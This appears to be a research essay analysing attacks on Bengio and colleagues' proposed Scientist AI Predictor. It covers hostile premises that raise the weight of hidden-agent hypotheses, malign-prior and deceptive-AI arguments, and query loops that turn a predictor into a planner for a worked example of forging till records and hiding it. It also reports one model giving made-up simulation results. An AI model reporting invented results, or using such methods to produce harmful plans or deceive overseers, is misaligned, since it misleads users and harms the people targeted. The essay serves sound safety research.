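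They tested this with six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they used GPT-4 in only some of the experiments. In the simplest experiment, they gave a model 50 flips of a biased coin and had it continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 further flips, more models left that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. With short written records of symptoms and diseases, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

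A Bayesian reasoner should also become more certain at a known rate as data accumulate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They named the small, artificial datasets as the main limitation of their study.

The failures on long continuations may be partly due to length alone. Falck and colleagues note that a model might stop treating the text as coin flips at any step, so even a small chance per step adds up. With a 1% chance per step, this would happen in 22% of runs of 25 steps and 63% of runs of 100. That wouldn't explain the failures on short runs of other data.

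In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but argued that it addressed the wrong question. Shuffling the same examples changes a model's predictions, so the model isn't doing exact Bayesian inference. But it can still predict almost as well as a model that is. They therefore measured the average number of extra bits needed to encode the next symbol using the model's probabilities instead of the Bayesian ones.

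After 256 symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's loss was 0.020 bits per symbol when there were two possible symbols and 0.039 when there were four. The 14B version's losses were 0.011 and 0.022. Before scoring, 1% of uniform guessing was mixed into the model's probabilities, so the figures describe a slightly smoothed model. On a harder task, continuing pairs of numbers that follow a noisy line, the 7B model's loss fell from 0.388 bits after 25 pairs to 0.131 after 100. The models were closer to the Bayesian forecaster than to one that only counts how often each symbol has appeared, especially when they had seen few symbols.

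This seems like a good reply if the question is how well language models forecast on average. It helps less with jailbreaks, because an attacker chooses the prompt. An inequality in the same paper implies that, with an average penalty of 0.020 bits, two random orderings of the same examples could still typically differ by up to 17 percentage points in the probability of the next symbol. That is an upper limit, and the real spread may be much smaller. But an attacker who can try many orderings will keep the one that works best, and we can infer little about that ordering from the average penalty.

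In a more recent reply, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When they started the model with five answers it had given independently, most of the drift disappeared. They note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

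The experiments did not test personas. But a chatbot's earlier replies are also part of its context, so the wording of its first few replies might strengthen a character even when the user provides no new evidence.

### Calculating a posterior and behaving like one

These results are for models that answer without reasoning first. Newer models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether this helps. One task was the game of twenty questions, with animals as the hypotheses. In the other, a model had to identify an invented protein from a series of measurements, and the prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed for an exact answer.

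Without reasoning, all five open models tested strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few measurements, and their success was at least 30% below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning, Qwen-3.6-35B and two versions of Gemma 4 gave nearly exact results on the simpler protein task, and the larger Gemma 4 matched the ideal agent throughout. On a version of the task with no exact formula, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported made-up results from one. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the ideal.

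A current model can do Bayesian inference when given a problem with a prior and likelihoods. A jailbreak prompt doesn't set out such a problem, and the model continues the text in whichever voice seems to fit. There is no particular reason to think the model calculates a posterior over speakers before it picks a voice, even if it could do so on request.

Training can also bring the unprompted behaviour closer to Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer from earlier choices. Gemma-2 9B was near chance at matching an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations. Fine-tuning it on the flights the user actually preferred raised the match rate to 69%, and fine-tuning it on the Bayesian assistant's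 recommendations, which are sometimes wrong about the user, raised it to 84%.

The better copy also made more sensible mistakes, usually giving more weight to the assistant's second choice than to its last. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained copies, and more accurately from the Bayesian one. This matters for the Scientist AI because its Predictor is also supposed to learn a posterior. The result suggests that the training target matters, though a task with three flights and four features is far simpler than modeling the world.

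### From characters to hypotheses

The measurements support the claim that context shifts which character speaks, roughly as accumulating evidence would. How well this transfers to a world model depends partly on why language models discount later examples. If the discount is a flaw, an accurate Predictor won't have it, and seven independent clues in a premise would move it as far as 40 examples move the language model in the table above. The Predictor would then be easier to shift than a chatbot, because it uses evidence better. If the discount reflects overlap between examples, an accurate Predictor would apply it too, and an attacker would look for clues that don't overlap. Details from different parts of one man's life probably overlap less than 40 answers to the same questionnaire.

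Order effects should be less of a problem for a world model, or at least easier to detect. A premise joins its clauses with "and", so their order doesn't affect its probability. If reordering the clauses changes the Predictor's answer, at least one of the answers is wrong. This test is harder to interpret with a chatbot because the order of remarks in a conversation often carries information.

Consistency between separate questions may be harder to achieve. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating reaching 95% and reaching a lower figure. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, apparently because the models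 used their earlier answers to stay consistent. The Predictor is stateless and never sees its earlier answers, so any consistency between them has to come from its training.

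## How a premise can raise the weight of an agent-containing hypothesis

The odds formula for characters also works for hypotheses. The hidden-agent hypothesis A replaces the hostile character, and its rival R is the same hypothesis without the agent. A's odds before the premise should be low. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agent needs extra instructions, which lower its weight because the prior favours shorter hypotheses. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" divide the weight by 2^10, or 1,024. The group expected elaborate scheming to take many more bits.

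In the till example, the manager may be typing false shortfalls into the record because he wants the cashier dismissed (A), or he may be copying the figures honestly (R). Suppose A takes ten more bits to describe than R, so the odds of A to R start at 1:1,024. A user then writes ten statements into the premise, such as that the manager fills in the record alone, that the paper receipts are gone, and that the shortfalls come only on this cashier's shifts. If each statement is twice as likely under A as under R, given the ones before it, each adds one bit of evidence for A. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, which offsets the ten extra bits of description and makes the two hypotheses equally likely.

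A ten-bit penalty protects well against bad luck. Records from an honest manager's shop can look suspicious by chance, but the probability that they favour A by 1,024 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 1,024. This bound holds because the likelihood ratio is never negative and its average under R, over everything that could happen in the shop, is at most one. However, the bound doesn't apply when a user writes the premise, because they can pick the suspicious details and leave out the rest.

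A premise that favours A by 1,024 to 1 must have a probability of at most 1 in 1,024 under R, because no likelihood can exceed one. This makes a rule that refuses improbable premises attractive, although such a rule has its own difficulties.

### Asserting the agent, or describing him

The equivalent of a role-play prompt is a premise that says outright that the manager invents the figures. A then has a weight of one, however many bits it takes to describe, because a statement is certain once we suppose it to be true. (The exception is a statement with a probability of exactly zero.)

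A factual premise has a stronger effect than an introduction in role-play, because the Predictor takes the premise as given, while an introduction is only evidence about who is speaking. The Predictor would treat the same sentence as evidence only if the system recorded it as a communication act, meaning something that a user claimed.

Often there is nothing wrong with supposing an agent. An auditor may want to know what next Friday's record would look like if the manager were cheating. The answer could mislead someone who receives only the number, but not someone who also sees the premise. The premise also leaves details open, such as how much money the manager will pretend is missing and how careful he is. The Predictor has to fill these in from training data about dishonest managers, unless the user fixes them too, for example by assuming that the manager's plan succeeds.

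In the formal version of 2026, Bengio and colleagues build premises from statements about the world. They don't count causal models among those statements, but note that the language could be extended to include them. A user can therefore suppose that the manager cheats, but not that a particular causal model is correct. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a user can still suppose that the supplier of the training data has been falsifying it.

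A premise that lists the manager's traits and lets the Predictor infer what he does is the equivalent of a persona description. To take made-up numbers, suppose managers who invent figures are four times as likely as honest ones to have heavy debts, sixteen times as likely to have lost an earlier job over false accounts, eight times as likely to have quarrelled with the cashier, and twice as likely to have sole access to the record. The four ratios multiply to 1,024, so these four traits have the same effect as the ten statements above. In practice the effect would be somewhat smaller, since debts and a lost job often go together.

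Traits should be weaker evidence for a world model than for a language model. A language model has learned from a great deal of fiction, where a man with debts and a grudge is rarely included by accident. A world model treats a novel as a record of what a novelist wrote, so novelists' habits shouldn't affect its estimate of how often indebted managers falsify accounts, provided the attribution step works properly.

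### Listing records that an agent explains best

A many-shot prompt corresponds to a list of records that never mention an agent but are best explained by someone pursuing a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works out how much such a list supports the hypothesis that an agent is present.

Orseau and colleagues began with two kinds of explanation that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished. We usually predict a planet's path from physics and an animal's behaviour from what it wants. They turned each kind of explanation into a probability distribution over behaviour, gave each a starting weight of one half, and compared them using Bayes' rule.

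The test used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which an object moves up, down, left or right. If the object is a device, a table of reactions determines its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. There are 24 such combinations and about 10^14 possible tables. If the object is an agent, it is trying to reach one of the four balloons and usually takes a shortest route. In both cases, the object can lapse at an unknown rate. The table below gives the results, converted from natural logarithms to bits.

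| What the object does | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 9.9 bits for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away | 16.6 bits for an agent |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 28 bits for a device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 3.6 bits for a device |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | 49 bits for an agent that can change its goal |
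| The same walk, if agents can't change goals | 40 bits for a device |

One direct walk to a balloon gives the agent explanation almost all of the ten bits it loses in Bengio and colleagues' example, because one goal predicts every move on the way, whereas a reaction table has to be learned one situation at a time. Similarly, a single goal predicts all the shortfalls in the till if each one comes the day before the owner reviews the cashier's contract. If the shortfalls are scattered over the year, a faulty note counter explains them about as well as anything does.

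The clumsy walk is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, so the agent doesn't have to be efficient. A user who invents records for a premise doesn't have to make them fit a perfect schemer. Random records are hard to explain with either an agent or a device, and they slightly favour the device, so padding a premise with odd details won't produce an agent.

The last two rows show that the evidence depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. The walk that changes direction is strong evidence against an agent if agents must keep one goal, but strong evidence for one if they can change goals. When a walk never changes direction, allowing for goal changes weakens the evidence for an agent only slightly, by at most about 6.7 bits over 100 steps. A world model with a very broad range of hypotheses will usually contain some agent that fits whatever records the user supplies,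 though a more contrived agent needs a longer description.

These figures come from a toy problem in which the observer knows the layout of the grid and there are only four possible goals, so specifying one takes two bits. The goals of a person in a shop would take more bits to describe. The example also uses equal starting weights, so it doesn't address whether hypotheses containing agents should start with a lower weight.

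### Who is acting, and how the world works

So far the agent has been one man in one shop. A user who wanted to affect answers about everything would need to raise the weight of a world-level hypothesis, which is usually much harder. The averaging formula shows why if we separate the two levels, with W for how the world works in general and s for what is going on in the case at hand:

P_n(y | x) = Σ_W P_n(W | x) × Σ_s P_n(s | x, W) × P_n(y | x, s, W)

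The weight of each W depends on all n training records and the premise. The weight of each s depends on what W implies about shops in general, on the premise, and on the few records about this shop.

For the manager, the starting odds come mainly from how often managers invent figures. If one in a thousand does, A starts about ten bits behind, as before. A larger dataset won't increase this gap, because it will make the Predictor more certain that the proportion is one in a thousand without changing the probability that the next manager invents figures.

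Characters in a language model are like s in this respect. Each training document had its own writer, so the model could learn how common each kind of writer is, but not who would write the next document. The model has to infer that from the user's text, starting afresh in each conversation.

More training data can widen the gap between R and a world-level hypothesis A. Suppose that, under A, the supplier of the training data distorts it slightly throughout, so A gives each record a probability 1% lower than R does. One record lowers A's weight relative to R by only 0.0145 bits, but a million records lower it by about 14,500 bits. A user would need about 14,510 statements, each twice as likely under A as under R, to make the two equally probable. Bengio and colleagues' formal version also limits the length of queries, so a query may not have room for that many.

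A single statement can carry much more than one bit. A user can assert that the supplier falsified the data, and no amount of data can stop the Predictor from reasoning from that premise. But the premise would have a probability of about 2^−14,510, so even a very lenient check for improbable premises would catch it. A premise about a dishonest manager is much harder to catch this way, because some managers are dishonest.

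### Hypotheses that agree on all the data so far

This protection fails if the supplier keeps the data accurate until some future date. A and R then predict every record so far equally well, so A keeps its starting odds however large the dataset is.

| Hypothesis | Starting handicap in bits | Bits lost over a million records | Statements needed for even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manager of one shop invents the figures | 10 | 0 | 10 |
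| The data supplier distorts every record slightly | 10 | 14,500 | 14,510 |
| The data supplier is accurate until a future date | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The ten statements in the last row would have to be about matters on which A and R make different predictions. For example, the user could suppose that audits after the date find errors in the supplier's figures, that the errors favour companies the supplier owns, and that a former employee describes a plan. No training record contradicts any of this, because the events haven't happened yet.

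Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a harmless version of the problem. A causal model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds fits every observation as well as a model with the arrow reversed. They also require the dataset to be informative, meaning that as it grows it must come to reveal as much about the causal model as the observable variables can. This requirement applies only in the limit. With any finite dataset, some hypotheses will differ only on cases the data haven't reached, and an attacker would choose to ask about those cases.

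If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−k, a Bayesian predictor loses at most k bits more than it over all the records the predictor will ever see. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a blog post about hidden agents in simplicity priors, one reader relied on this limit to argue that an agent-containing hypothesis can't do much damage over time. Another replied that the limit restricts how much error there can be but not when it happens, so a hypothesis with goals could predict accurately for as long as necessary and then be wrong at the moment that helps it most. It could also be wrong about hypothetical situations that are unlikely to come about.

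The second commenter seems right, and the objection is stronger for the Scientist AI. The limit applies to a predictor that updates after each mistake. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset and then answers many users, so a false answer doesn't lower A's weight until someone records the error and trains a new version. If the user's premise never comes true, nobody will find out whether the answer was right.

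### How much weight a hidden agent starts with

Researchers disagree about how large a disadvantage agent-containing hypotheses start with. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a low weight. Describing an agent takes extra bits, which lowers the hypothesis's prior. The network that approximates the posterior also has limited computing power, and working out an agent's long-term plan would leave less of it for accurate predictions elsewhere. An agentic theory would then have a lower likelihood as well as a lower prior, which they called a double penalty. They added that the threat needs more research.

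Even a small accuracy penalty per record would be useful, since it adds up over a large dataset. But the penalty depends on the agent's planning making ordinary predictions less accurate. If the supplier only has to report accurately until a certain date, the Predictor may have no plan to work out before then, and the penalty could be close to zero.

Agents also may not always need longer descriptions. Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics gives the shorter account. For a thermostat, the mechanical and goal-based accounts are about equally simple. For the network that chose moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" takes a few words.

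Go also appears in a talk by Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, but there the example suggests that agency is improbable. If about one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, a player choosing at random has a probability of 0.01^100, or 10^−200 (about 664 bits), of playing well throughout. Bengio concluded that agentic predictors occupy a tiny part of the space of possible predictors, so training is unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

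That argument is about what kind of Predictor training produces, not how much weight an accurate Predictor should give to agents in the world. Listing the winning moves one at a time takes 664 bits, but a program that searches through possible continuations could be short and still play well, given enough computing time. How heavily the prior penalizes agents therefore depends partly on whether it counts computing time. Orseau and colleagues found this problem in their own method. If it penalizes devices for computation but doesn't penalize agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent, so they proposed a heavier penalty on goals.

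In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that hidden agents might add very little complexity to a hypothesis. He was considering the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which covers every possible computer program and, like the Scientist AI's prior, favours short ones. Some short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's restatement of the argument, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose few simple rules can produce very rich behaviour. In some of these universes intelligent life would evolve without anyone writing it into the program, so the agents would add almost nothing to the program's length.

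Some of the inhabitants might realise that people elsewhere use such programs to make predictions, and want to influence those people. They would make their universe output accurate predictions so that their program gained weight, then distort a prediction when an important decision depended on it.

To predict what a certain camera will record, the honest program has to specify the laws of physics and also where the camera is, on which planet and at what time. The program with hidden agents doesn't have to specify the location, because its inhabitants can work out for themselves where the important decisions are. By this argument it could be as short as the honest program, or shorter, and Christiano thought it plausible that programs with hidden agents have a combined weight of more than one in a million or one in a billion.

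*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who was partly persuaded because the universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is a computer somewhere in the universe. The predictor's observations could as easily come from inside a star, so the prior needs extra bits to specify a robot on an inhabited planet. A civilisation that cares only about decision-makers doesn't need most of those bits.

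The author says the argument requires another universe with simple laws, where life evolves fairly early, because a very late moment takes many bits to specify. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to run many simulations. The hypothesis containing them should lose weight each time an important moment passes without interference. In a reply to an earlier post by the same author, Wei Dai argued that it needn't, since the simulators could keep starting new simulations from the undisturbed history. The author thinks a predictor would still learn that nobody is interfering, though perhaps only after many years, and guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

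*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a problem about computation. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so the inhabitants of a program can't simulate people who use it. They could influence this prior, but they couldn't reason about it well enough to use that influence. They would have to study some practical substitute instead. But a practical predictor would favour fast programs, and theirs is slow because it simulates a whole universe, much of it irrelevant to the prediction. They therefore couldn't influence the substitute.

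One commenter replied that a rough understanding might be enough for the inhabitants. Similarly, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials choose whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a copy of the government and hiring ten more experts. The commenter conceded that a predictor that already made the best possible use of its computing power would not have this problem, because no agent inside it could predict more efficiently.

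The speed objection seems strong against the idea that simulated universes endanger the Scientist AI, because the Scientist AI has limited computing power. The 2026 design also seems to remove much of the advantage that Christiano described. Its variables have names, such as a sentence about rain in Montreal on a given day, and a causal model takes the name as input, so the honest model doesn't have to use bits to locate the right camera. This doesn't rule out ordinary agents in our world, like the data supplier, and Bengio and colleagues only assume that mechanisms able to support a difficult harmful plan make up a small part of the space of models.

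The disagreement matters less for adversarial queries than for a Predictor that nobody is trying to trick. As the starting weight falls, the length of the hostile premise required grows only slowly. A starting weight of one in a thousand requires ten statements, and one in a billion requires thirty. The same is true of hostile prompts. Whether any training records distinguish A from R matters far more, as the 14,510 statements in the table show.

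### What the extra weight buys

Under the averaging formula, A can move an answer by at most its weight, w. In the ten-bit example, this limit is 3 percentage points after five statements and 50 after ten. Making a risk look smaller is harder, because the answer can't fall below (1 − w) times what it would be without A. To make a 10% risk of harm look like 0.1%, an attacker must raise w to at least 99%, which takes seventeen statements.

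## Questions that ask what an agent would do, or assume a goal was reached

In every attack so far, the user had to raise the weight of a hidden-agent hypothesis. A user can skip this step by asking the world model directly for an agent's work. They can ask what a very capable schemer would do next, or which plan somebody followed, given that the plan succeeded. An accurate answer to either question helps a schemer, even if every hypothesis behind it is true and nobody has tampered with the data.

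### Planning by assuming success

Suppose the shop's manager wants the cashier gone by Friday. Managers in this position do one of three things. They say nothing and hope the cashier resigns, they ask the cashier to leave, or they forge till records so that the owner dismisses the cashier. A user supplies the premise that the cashier was gone by Friday and asks which of the three the manager did. By Bayes' rule,

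P(plan | goal reached) = P(plan) × P(goal reached | plan) / P(goal reached)

The denominator is the same for every plan, so the answer is proportional to how common a plan is times how often it works. The figures below are invented.

| Plan | How common | How often it works | Product | Probability, given success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.00090 | 32% |
| Asks the cashier to leave | 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.00099 | 35% |
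| Forges the records | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.00090 | 32% |

When the question assumes the goal was reached, the probability of forgery rises from 0.1% to about 32%, although the premise doesn't mention forgery. Forgery works 900 times as often as saying nothing, so success is 9.8 bits of evidence for forgery over saying nothing. This single clause provides almost as much evidence as the ten statements in the previous section combined.

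An investigator looking into the cashier's departure would want this answer. But someone who treats the premise as a goal and the answer as advice uses the same calculation to plan. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and neuroscience call this planning as inference, and have long used versions of it because it lets them choose actions with the same tools they use to make predictions.

In this form, the query is a poor way to choose a plan. Saying nothing gets 32% of the probability, even though it fails 999 times in a thousand, because so many managers do it. A user can reduce this effect by assuming more than one success. If the query says that the manager used the same plan on two cashiers and both were gone within the week, each plan's success rate is squared, and the probability of forgery rises to 98.7%.

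The user can also reverse the question and ask how probable success is under each plan. The answer then doesn't depend on how common each plan is, and forgery has the highest probability of success, at 0.9. Bengio described something similar in April 2026 to Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said one could ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

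The safety goal makes a large difference. Suppose forgery avoids serious harm to the cashier only 1% of the time, while the other two plans always avoid it. The probability of success without harm is then 0.001 for saying nothing, 0.01 for asking and 0.009 for forgery, so asking has a slightly higher probability than forgery. If the user instead conditions on success without harm, the probability of forgery falls from 32% to about 0.5%. This only works if the safety goal covers the right kind of harm. If it mentions only physical injury, forgery's probability of success returns to 0.9, and a user who wants the forgery will leave the safety goal out.

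### Why harder goals favour more ruthless plans

Dividing both sides of the formula by P(plan) gives the factor by which success raises a plan's probability:

P(plan | goal reached) / P(plan) = P(goal reached | plan) / P(goal reached)

The numerator can't exceed one, so the factor is at most 1 / P(goal reached). If the goal is reached half the time, assuming that it was reached can at most double the probability of any plan, so the probability of forgery can't rise above 0.2%. In the example above, the probability of reaching the goal is only 0.00279, so the factor could be as large as 358, and for forgery it is 323.

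The table below keeps the same three plans and changes the goal.

| Assumed outcome | Success if he says nothing | Success if he asks | Success if he forges | Probability of forgery, given success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cashier leaves within ten years | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.2% |
| The cashier leaves by Friday | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 32% |
| The cashier leaves by Friday and gives up a month's pay | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 94% |

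Forgery works less often for the hardest goal than for the others, but the alternatives almost never work, so assuming the goal was reached makes forgery more likely. That is true only if ruthlessness improves the odds of reaching the goal. If the assumed outcome were that the cashier won a lottery, none of the plans would help, and forgery would stay at 0.1%. For many hard goals ruthlessness probably does help, since a manager who is willing to forge records can also do everything an honest manager can.

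If the owner would have stopped any forgery he noticed, then a forgery that worked most likely went unnoticed. So when a question assumes the forgery worked, the Predictor will also give a high probability to the manager having hidden it, even if nobody asked about deception.

### Asking what a capable agent would do

A user can assume a skilled agent instead of a successful outcome, for example by asking what a very clever manager with no scruples would do to be rid of the cashier by Friday. Such a manager picks plans by how well they work, so the answer will tend to be an effective plan even though the question doesn't assume any outcome. This is close to a role-play prompt. An answer about an ordinary manager includes the mistakes ordinary managers make, but an answer about a supremely capable one is limited mainly by how well the Predictor can judge what works.

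Unlike a character, the Predictor can't suggest a plan, only give the probability of one. That is less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose a plan has ten steps, with four options at each step. There are about a million such plans, but the user can build one with forty questions, because

P(plan | goal) = P(step 1 | goal) × P(step 2 | step 1, goal) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2, goal) × …

The user asks for the probabilities of the four options for step 1, draws one at random in those proportions, adds it to the premise and moves on to step 2. If the answers are accurate, the finished plan is an exact sample from the distribution over plans given success. A language model writes text in the same way, one word at a time, so a few lines of code make a model that only reports probabilities behave much like one that writes text.

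The user still has to think of the options, but the Explainer may help. Bengio and colleagues say the system can return the Explainer's intermediate statements along with its probability estimate, so that people can see the reasoning. If the question is whether the cashier will be gone by Friday, those statements will presumably include ways it could happen.

In their earlier paper, from 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent "intentionally or inadvertently", for instance by designing a system that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carries out the answers. If the system also feeds new observations back in, it can become aware of its own situation. They call the surrounding code scaffolding.

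In the loop for the till, the code might first query the Predictor about what a capable manager would do, and the likeliest answer might be to copy the owner's signature. The code copies it, adds to the premise that the owner has noticed nothing, and queries what the manager would do next. The Predictor is stateless, but this hardly matters here because the code stores the history and resends it with each query.

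The 2025 paper describes three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. It argues that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way agents are, and that the Scientist AI has no goals and very few affordances. In the loop, the Predictor supplies the intelligence, and the code supplies the goal and the affordances. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about a language model without assistant training. The model has no goals of its own, but somebody can put a goal in its input at every turn and act on its output, which is roughly what a person with that goal would have written.

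### Results so good that an AI probably produced them

In the cases so far, the user knew the question was about an agent. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe how a user can bring an agent into a question by accident. They treat a language model as a predictor of what would be observed in the world, such as text on a website, and a prompt as an observation that the predictor takes as given. They asked whether people could safely get useful work from such a predictor, for example by describing the title page of an excellent research paper and having it predict the rest.

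The difficulty is that the predictor also has to infer who wrote the paper. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the best explanation was a brilliant human player, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. As AI systems improve, more kinds of impressive results are likely to come from an AI, and the range has presumably grown since 2023. Hubinger and colleagues thought it fairly safe to predict human writing, even by unusual people, but not writing by AI systems, which may have aims of their own.

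Their main example is a full solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If a user supposes that such a solution appears within a year, the likeliest explanation may be that a deceptive AI wrote it to manipulate whoever reads it. The AI would only have to publish the right text and expect people to ask a predictor about it, without breaking into anything. In the terms used here, this is a hidden-agent hypothesis, and the user has raised its weight by asking for something very good.

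The predictor doesn't have to be very capable for this to matter. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. It would be unwise to trust that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human. The predictor also doesn't need examples of such AIs in its training data, as long as it can work out that they might exist.

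They also argue that some premises are too improbable to be safe. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a malign superintelligence already existing in secret, and suppose this AI would ensure that whatever the premise describes is observed. The probability that the AI exists, given the premise, then depends on how likely the observation is by ordinary means. If that likelihood is 1 in 100, the probability that the AI exists is about 1%. It rises to about 50% if the likelihood is 1 in 10,000, and to about 99% if it is 1 in a million.

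When a premise has many details, it seems too strong to assume that the AI would bring about exactly this observation. Hubinger and colleagues note that the threshold falls if the AI is less likely to do so. If it would do so only one time in a thousand, its weight in the last case drops from 99% to 9%. But an attacker can keep adding achievements to the premise until the ordinary explanation is just as improbable.

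Using one answer as the premise for the next makes this worse. A user who feeds each predicted paper back in as an existing one describes an increasingly improbable world, because a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Separate questions avoid this build-up, but if each has an independent probability p of drawing on a deceptive AI, the user should expect this to happen after about 1/p questions.

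Their evidence that models make this inference is thin. GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and then attributed it to "an AI writer". When they asked it for the author before it had written any text, it gave a human name. This fits the idea that the model inferred the author from the text, but it is a single example, and they point out that the model's fine-tuning may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

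Most of the remedies Hubinger and colleagues propose either describe a world where powerful AI is unlikely or ask for less impressive results. They also identify a problem with the whole approach. Predicting the future is fairly safe if malign AIs are unlikely to exist, but dangerous if they are likely, which is when people most need help. Without a remedy, the predictor does nothing to reduce the overall risk.

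### What changes when the answer is about truth

Hubinger and colleagues' predictor can only be given premises about what somebody would observe, because its data are observations. The Scientist AI is also supposed to accept premises about facts, which should help. A fake solution can satisfy the premise that a paper claims to solve alignment, but not the premise that alignment is solved. The second premise therefore doesn't raise the probability of a malign AI that only wants to deceive readers. It still raises the probability of an AI that really did solve the problem, and that AI may have had its own reasons for doing so.

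The form of the question matters at least as much. Suppose the user's premise is that a paper claiming to solve alignment appears next year. Suppose also that, given this premise, the author is equally likely to be a human or a malign AI. A human would recommend some method M 20% of the time, while the AI would recommend it 90% of the time because M leaves the AI in control. The Predictor should then give a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 to the paper recommending M.

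Now suppose that M is sound in 90% of the cases in which a human recommends it, but in only 5% of the cases in which the AI does. If the paper recommends M, there is an 82% probability that the AI wrote it and only about a 20% probability that M is sound. So a user who asks what the paper would advise gets the malign author's advice, but one who asks whether that advice is sound learns that it probably isn't. A language model that writes out the paper gives the advice without this warning.

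This seems to be the clearest advantage of the Scientist AI over a language model for such questions. The advantage depends on the Predictor having learned to distinguish what is true from what people say, which Bengio and colleagues treat as an assumption that still has to be tested in experiments. It also does nothing about plans like the forgery, because the forgery would work and the user asked for nothing more.

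### Whether misuse and agents are separate problems

Some critics of the 2025 proposal think it draws too sharp a line between agents and systems that only answer questions. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess-playing AI, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that only learns from observations. The critics reply that anyone could train a classifier to rate chess moves, and that playing the move it rates highest would turn it into a chess player without changing the network. Another objection is that an honest answer to how a disease could be cured might be a series of steps that includes building a powerful AI agent. A person who followed the steps would end up with the agent that the design was meant to avoid.

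Defenders of the proposal argue that the two systems choose their outputs differently. An agent chooses outputs for their effects, so if it expects people to resist one, it chooses another that will get past them. An honest Predictor's answer depends on what is true, whether or not the user will act on it. (Predictions that affect their own outcome complicate this, since the truth then depends on the answer.) So if a user reads the forgery plan and throws it away, the Predictor won't try another way to get it carried out.

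That reply works well when a person reads one answer and thinks about it. It is weaker for plans, because a plan chosen for its success already accounts for the people who would try to stop it, as with the manager covering his tracks. It mostly fails when code queries the Predictor in a loop, because the code keeps querying until something works and picks each action for its effects. The combined system then has the property that the Predictor lacks.

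Bengio and colleagues mostly don't dispute this. In the 2026 paper they say that their guarantees cover misalignment and agency that arise within the Predictor, but don't rule out its use in an agentic system. They leave safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work. Bengio also told Wiblin that the guarantee doesn't cover misuse, and that somebody could simply remove the guardrail. He has come to think that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. The 2025 paper proposes guardrails against both misuse and accidental agents, but says that technical measures alone can't deal with either, and that laws, regulation and treaties are needed too.

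Treating these as separate problems is reasonable if the question is what training puts into the Predictor. The main theorem is about Predictors whose errors line up in a harmful way. The forgery answer contains no error, so the theorem does not rule it out. The separation also helps with auditing, because in a loop built around the Predictor, the goal is written in the premise or the code, where an auditor with access can read it. An agent trained by reward may have goals that nobody wrote down.

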